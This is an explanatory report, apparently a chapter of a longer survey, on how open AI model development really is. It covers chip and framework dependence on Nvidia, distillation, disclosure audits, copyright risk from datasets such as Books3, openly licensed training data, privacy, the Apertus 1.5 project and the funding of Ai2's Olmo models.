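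Some critics think none of this changes who controls AI. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of this argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024. They accept that open releases let people inspect, reuse and extend AI systems. But building and selling a model also takes computing power, specialised chips, programming frameworks and access to customers, and a few large companies dominate all of these. Openness can even strengthen those companies, since they can easily absorb what outsiders build on their frameworks.

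The evidence since then supports them most clearly on chips. Puro-2B is about as cheap and open as a useful model gets, yet it relied on Nvidia for its cards, its training program and over half of its data. Nvidia's terms allow people to train on much of that data but not to redistribute it, so anyone repeating the work has to get it from Nvidia. The company's licence also restricts how people can rent out RTX 5090 cards, and its drivers block direct communication between them. The Tsinghua team got around the blocks, and one change more than doubled the speed at which 24 cards could combine their results. The team wanted to publish everything, but it left the details of that change, a piece of process knowledge, out of its report because of Nvidia's licence. The recipe works without the change, but more slowly.

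Builders can train models on chips from companies other than Nvidia. AMD trained Instella on its own processors, and the Tsinghua team trained an earlier model on Ascend chips. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes growing use of Chinese hardware. But these chips also come from large companies, so although builders have a choice of supplier, the supply of chips is still far from open.

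The argument about frameworks has held up less well. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else, and tuned many of them to their own chips. Widder and his co-authors would predict this. But anyone can copy and change an open framework, as the Puro-2B and Apertus teams did with Megatron, whereas nobody can do that with a chip.

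The market for open-weight models has been easier to enter than one might expect from the critics' account. Mistral, a French start-up, had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, before Qwen overtook both. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of the text produced by leading open models fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27% by January 2026. Customers can abandon a supplier of open models within months. But Qwen's 69% share of new derivatives is larger than Mistral's or Meta's ever was, and most of the recent challengers are big companies or well-funded laboratories.

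Adapting models has also spread much further than building them. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released were altered versions of Chinese ones. Some were fine-tuned, and others were only compressed or converted to run on different hardware. Only a few American developers, including Nvidia, Arcee AI and Thinking Machines Lab, released large models of their own. The companies that adapted Chinese models had the weights, and many had skilled engineers, but most either lacked the money for a pretraining run or chose not to spend it.

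Widder and his co-authors are therefore right that openness alone doesn't spread control over the most capable models. Publishing data and recipes has let university departments build small models, which matters for research and for languages or subjects that large companies neglect. It has done little to reduce the computing needed to compete at the frontier, where every developer can use the same published efficiency gains to train a larger model.

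### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a rival that publishes nothing, through distillation. The rival's model acts as the teacher and the new one as the student:

1. Write or collect a large set of questions.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, with its reasoning if the provider shows it.
3. Discard answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. Train the student to imitate the rest.

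This needs only access to the teacher's answers. Suppose a company wants 100,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each, or 500 million tokens. At the prices in Hugging Face's survey, they would cost about $2,200 from GLM-5.2 and $25,000 from Claude Fable 5. Paying experts to write them would cost far more.

DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. By May 2026, the version based on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had 24.7 million downloads, almost exactly as many as R1. R1 is too large for most people to run, so distillation made some of its reasoning ability available to people who could not use R1 itself.

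Distillation rarely replaces open ingredients altogether, because the student has to be a competent model before it can learn much from worked solutions. In this example, DeepSeek started from other companies' open weights. A team without a base model would still need trillions of tokens of text and a pretraining run. Teacher models can supply part of that text. About 13% of Puro-2B's pool came from two Nvidia collections of synthetic text, and AMD used a Qwen model to produce its mathematics problems.

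A closed laboratory can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning, limiting the number of requests or banning accounts that seem to be collecting training data. It can't do much about answers that customers have already published. A developer who releases weights gives up these controls, because anyone can run the model privately and generate as much text as they can afford. Weights are therefore more useful for building new models than one would expect from comparing them to compiled software.

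Distillation can pose a safety problem because a student trained only on its teacher's mathematical outputs may gain much of the teacher's skill but none of its refusals. The student may also pick up habits that nobody chose. Outsiders could read its training data but not trace those habits back through the teacher, as is the case with the text that OpenAI's models wrote for Olmo 3.

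## Why few developers release everything

Ai2 published Olmo 3's training text, including text that OpenAI's models generated, but most developers don't name their main sources, let alone publish the text. They have legal and commercial reasons for this, and a developer that wants to release everything also needs funding for the work.

### What developers disclose

The October 2026 audit by Islam and Zaman covers 41 releases from 17 model families. It uses 24 yes-or-no questions about pretraining, taken from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led scorecard for AI companies. Fifteen of the questions concern the origin, processing and contents of the training data. The rest cover computing, training methods, reliance on other models, and overlap between the training data and tests.

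The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 out of 24, and the 14 that Islam and Zaman class as reproducible averaged 16.07. The best open-weight release scored 10 and the worst reproducible one scored 14, although some of that gap follows from how the groups were defined.

| Requirement | Open-weight releases that met it (of 27) | Reproducible releases that met it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 23 | 14 |
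| Reasons for processing the data | 14 | 14 |
| Enough about the data to replicate it | 0 | 14 |
| Training code | 0 | 14 |
| Share of each subject area in the data | 0 | 3 |
| Share of each language in the data | 2 | 0 |
| Overlap between the data and test questions | 0 | 0 |

Only two of the 41 releases met the requirement to report the computing used in the final training run, and two met the requirement to report how long development took.

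The scoring is strict. A developer that searches its training data for some of its tests but not all of them gets no credit for reporting overlap between the two. Ai2 gets no credit for the mix of languages in Olmo 3's data because it didn't publish a breakdown, even though anyone can count them. Fully open models therefore score low mostly because of gaps in their documentation, which outsiders can fill by examining the data. Outsiders can't do this for open-weight models, because their training data isn't released.

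New versions often disclose less than the ones they replace. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. New versions lost points on 38 individual questions and gained them on 28, a net loss of about 0.4 points per version. The total can also stay the same while the points come from different questions. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3's report gained points for web crawling, subject areas and hardware, and lost them for the computing used in the final run, the company that supplied it, and the other models involved.

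The decline may be smaller than it looks. Islam and Zaman scored the documents available in 2026, so developers had years to add to the records of their older models. They also gave no credit for an unchanged practice unless the developer had stated that the earlier description still applied.

Scores on the full transparency index fell more steeply. Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average company scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and that training data and computing were among the most opaque subjects. The questions and the list of companies had changed, so the averages aren't directly comparable. IBM scored 95, so a large company can evidently answer most of the questions if it wants to.

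In the audit, 14 releases gave enough information to replicate their data, while Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable releases met the OSI's data requirement. These results seem to conflict, probably because the samples differ. Mozilla focused on prominent models that compete with closed ones, while Islam and Zaman included research models such as Pythia, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, which few people would now choose for a product. In its introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss consortium for releasing its weights, data and training code, so Mozilla evidently didn't mean its finding to cover every open model.

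### Books3 and the risk of publishing a dataset

Copyright owners can sue only over copying they know about or have good reason to suspect. A novelist can search published training data for her book. If the developer keeps the data private, she has to rely on membership tests, which are poor at identifying a single work, or sue and ask the court to order disclosure.

EleutherAI released the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, on the last day of 2020. Its 886 gigabytes of text came from 22 sources, including Books3, about 108 gigabytes of books from a piracy site called Bibliotik. Meta named Books3 as a source in its paper on the first Llama model, and three authors cited that disclosure when they sued Meta in July 2023. Meta released Llama 2 later that month without a list of named sources. That was too soon for the lawsuit alone to explain the change, but other developers could see that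 naming a source had given plaintiffs evidence to cite against Meta.

Also that July, Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, used takedown notices to get Books3 removed from the web. By 2024 the Pile was also gone from its original site. Copies still circulate, but anyone who wants to repeat Pythia's training on the same text now has to use an unofficial one. A fully open model can therefore become less open after its release, even if its developer doesn't change any files.

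Developers that kept their data private had used the same books. According to the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic downloaded Books3, with its 196,640 books, in 2021 and later took millions more from other pirate libraries. Secrecy delayed public knowledge of this, but the details came out through the lawsuit.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in that case that training a model on books was fair use, the American copyright exception that permits some copying without the owner's permission. He also ruled that fair use did not cover keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the Llama case because the authors who sued offered too little evidence that the model harmed the market for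 their books. He warned that training without permission would be illegal in many other circumstances.

Neither ruling does much to reassure a developer that wants to publish its data. Copying a book to train a model and giving copies to the public are different acts under copyright law, so a court could excuse the training without excusing the publication. Chhabria did not decide a separate claim that Meta had passed pieces of the books to other users while downloading them.

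The potential cost is large for a non-profit. American law normally sets minimum damages of $750 for each registered work. If every book in Books3 qualified, the minimum would be about $147 million, and at the rate in Anthropic's settlement, the total would be about $590 million. Many would not qualify. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but its settlement covered fewer than half a million works. Even a small fraction of these sums, though, could force a research group to close.

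### Training only on openly licensed text

A developer can avoid most of this risk by training on text that anyone may lawfully share. In June 2025 EleutherAI released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of such text, with partners including Hugging Face, the start-up Poolside and the US Library of Congress. It includes public-domain books, government documents, research papers and openly licensed code. People sometimes attach a free licence to material they don't own, so someone had to check by hand where each source came from, which made the work slow.

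*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, that the team trained on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed text. They performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. The Comma models did well on tests of knowledge and programming but worse on some tests of common sense. This may be because people write about daily life mostly in blogs and forum posts, which rarely carry a free licence.

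Llama 2 was nearly two years old by then, and the Comma models were well behind the best open-weight models of 2025. But those models had far larger training budgets, so the comparison with Llama is a fairer test of how much performance is lost by training only on openly licensed text. It suggests that the loss is small at this scale. There may not be enough openly licensed text for a much larger model, though. The longer Comma run already had to repeat some sources many times, and Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 on almost three times as many tokens.

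### Personal information

Free licences don't solve the privacy problem, since a court record or a public-domain document can contain somebody's address. Automatic filters catch email addresses and phone numbers more reliably than paragraphs that identify someone without naming them, and they work less well on images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined 0.1% of CommonPool, a public index of online pictures for training image models, and found passports, credit cards and more than 800 job applications.

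European data protection law lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data in some circumstances, but a developer that has released a dataset can't erase the data from copies other people have downloaded. People can check a public dataset for their own details and complain, which they can't do with a private one, but for someone with reason to fear being found, this doesn't make up for the risk of exposure.

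### Apertus 1.5

Switzerland's Apertus project tries to publish as much as it legally can. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project chose the data for version 1.5, which came out in October 2026 and can process images and audio as well as text. The team used only datasets that anyone can download, and published a list of them with their versions and licences.

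| Precaution | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | If a website's robots.txt file, which gives instructions to crawlers, now excludes the page, the team also drops copies from earlier crawls | Can't change a model that has already learned from the page |
| Licence review | The team excludes collections limited to research or non-commercial use, and those that require adaptations to carry the same licence | A dataset's licence doesn't settle who owns each page in it |
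| Removal of private details | Software removes personal information from the text | Filters miss some of it |
| Goldfish loss | Training skips the prediction of some randomly chosen tokens, so the model is less able to learn long passages word for word | Doesn't affect the copies in the public datasets |
| Gated weights | People must accept a use policy before downloading, and the project can then send them updates | The Apache 2.0 licence lets them pass the weights on |

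A new text source had to pass the legal review and improve the model. To test for improvement, the team trained a small model for 40,000 steps on FineWeb, then for 10,000 steps on a better selection of web pages, with the new source making up 30% of the text in the second phase. They accepted a source only if it beat the Apertus 1.0 mixture.

Honoring opt-outs is much less demanding than getting permission. For MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, dropping every site known to have opted out would remove about 2% of the collection, while keeping only sites whose robots.txt files appear in the project's database would remove about 96%. The team chose the first rule, so most of what it kept comes from sites whose wishes nobody had checked. That may be lawful, but it falls well short of consent. The team notes that it couldn't apply opt-outs at all to some image datasets, because they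 record only the company that hosts each picture, not the page it came from.

Xu and colleagues also relied mainly on the original publishers to filter images and audio. They blocked dangerous websites to protect the supercomputer's network, but say this was not a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content. This gap is significant because abuse images were discovered in LAION-5B.

The models are useful despite the legal precautions. The 8-billion-parameter version outperforms other fully open models of its class on knowledge and questions about different cultures, and it follows instructions better than every model in the comparison, including open-weight ones. Specialised models are still better at perceiving detail in images and transcribing English. Both sizes did better than Apertus 1.0 on nearly every test.

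These scores can't show how much the precautions hurt performance, because the team didn't train an otherwise identical model without them. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several members of the project, comes closer by comparing 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without the pages whose owners had opted out. Excluding those pages barely affected general knowledge, but the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when major publishers' pages were missing. The loss could grow if more sites opt out, particularly those with the best writing.

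Copyright is therefore a good reason not to publish some datasets, but a weaker reason to withhold all details about them. A developer that can't publish its text could still list its sources and the proportion from each, as Meta once did. Fear of lawsuits may well explain why developers withhold these details, but it is hard to defend as a legal obstacle when the developer wants to hide unlawful copying.

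### What a company gives away

A developer that publishes its recipe also saves its competitors money. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up to 82% of the computing in a training effort. At that share, the developer spends about 4.6 GPU-hours on experiments for every GPU-hour of the final run. The share varies a lot, and was about 37% for SmolLM3.

Ai2 uses the 82% figure to argue for openness, since other laboratories need not repeat experiments whose results are public. This is a good argument to make to a government or a charity, which wants the whole field to benefit. But a company that sells access to its models pays for experiments that would also help its rivals if published, so the same figure gives it a reason to keep its results private. The incentive to withhold results is strongest for post-training, where good tasks are scarce and expensive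 to make.

Customers rarely push developers to release their training data. Qwen's models are downloaded far more than Ai2's, even though Ai2 publishes its data and Qwen doesn't, so a company loses little business by keeping its data private. Publishing data can also hurt a developer's reputation, since outsiders could search Olmo 3's data for leaked test questions but not its competitors' data. A cautious manager could conclude that publishing data would earn goodwill but add legal risk, cause embarrassment and strengthen rivals.

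Releasing only the weights gives a company some of the benefits of a full release without most of the drawbacks. The weights attract developers, who build tools for the model and may later pay for hosting or a larger version. The company doesn't have to share the training data and methods it needs to make its next model. This helps explain why many companies release only the weights.

### Whether Ai2 has stopped building large models

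Fully open developers usually depend on funders who don't need to earn their money back from the model. Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under the instructions of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. Its board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether charitable money was best spent on keeping pace with technology companies.

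Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi and several colleagues, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led the Olmo project. GeekWire reported, citing unnamed sources, that the foundation was replacing its general annual funding for Ai2 with grants for specific proposals, and expected to favour practical applications over open foundation models. A foundation spokesperson replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the foundation was still developing its funding strategies. In his June farewell post on Interconnects, Lambert wrote that it was clear after Olmo 3 that changes were coming, that he never got another big post-training project going, and that Ai2 was going through a "rebuild".

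Even so, Ai2's statements suggest that it has not given up training large Olmo models from scratch. Hilf said in March that work on Olmo would continue and that the programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded. In May, Iz Beltagy, who had returned to lead research on the Olmo team, listed "scaled pretraining" among its plans. On 1 October, *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) announced new training software and called it one of the core systems behind "the next generation of Olmo". Ai2 designed the software for models approaching a trillion parameters or more, so it would be of little use to a laboratory that planned to train only small ones.

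According to Ai2's public statements, the Olmo line has not ended, but its future scale is uncertain because the statements don't include a size or release date for the next large Olmo. The Olmicro suite of language models, which Ai2 released on 30 November, has models of at most 2.7 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the size of the larger Olmo 3. Software and plans are weaker evidence that the line will continue than a finished model would be, and the people who left took process knowledge that Ai2's reports can't fully replace.

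### Nvidia and public funding

Much of Ai2's computing now comes from a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure for Science, which has $152 million over five years. Nvidia is contributing $77 million and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) about $75 million. The money supports a cluster of Nvidia processors near Austin, Texas, which GeekWire reported had started operating in May 2026. Ai2 uses the cluster for language models, models that handle images and video, and AI agents, and works with scientists in fields such as biology, energy and materials.

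The project funded by the NSF and Nvidia is large by academic standards, but it averages only about $30 million a year. Lambert's proposal for fully open models on the scale of DeepSeek's would have cost $50 million to $250 million a year. The project is a research programme covering several kinds of model, not a single attempt to match the best open-weight developers.

Nvidia says publicly that it provides this support because science needs shared infrastructure. Jack Wells, who directs its work with universities and research computing centres, said in Ai2's announcement that the cluster would create an open ecosystem and get the most out of every hour of computing. That reason may be sincere, but it doesn't explain why a chip company also pays to develop its own Nemotron models and gives away much of their training data.

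The most likely commercial reason for a chipmaker to release open models is that cheap models increase demand for chips. If a customer has $100 to spend on AI and a closed model's developer takes $40 of it as profit, only $60 goes to computing. If the model is free, the customer can spend all $100 on computing. On a podcast that radio.dk carries, one speaker said that Nvidia "is trying to commoditize open models", and that Amazon, which also makes chips, was doing something similar. This is an outsider's interpretation, not Nvidia's own account of its motives.

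Nvidia's releases are consistent with its interest in selling chips. Datasets are useful mainly to people who train models, and training takes many chips. The Apertus team took about 22% of the text in the last main stage of its pretraining from Nvidia's datasets, and Tsinghua University relied on them even more heavily for Puro-2B. Nvidia is much less open about the chips themselves, as the Tsinghua team found.

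This arrangement suits open developers as long as Nvidia's interests match theirs. Nvidia could stop if its data helped another chipmaker more than it helped Nvidia, or if new managers preferred to sell models. Lambert doubts that the funding would outlast Jensen Huang's time in charge.

Switzerland provides more direct public support. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and train the models on its Alps supercomputer. They don't need customers to justify publishing the data, but they have limited computing power. For version 1.5, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the 4 trillion additional tokens it had planned for both models, but trained the 70-billion-parameter model on only about 2 trillion to free resources for the next Apertus project.
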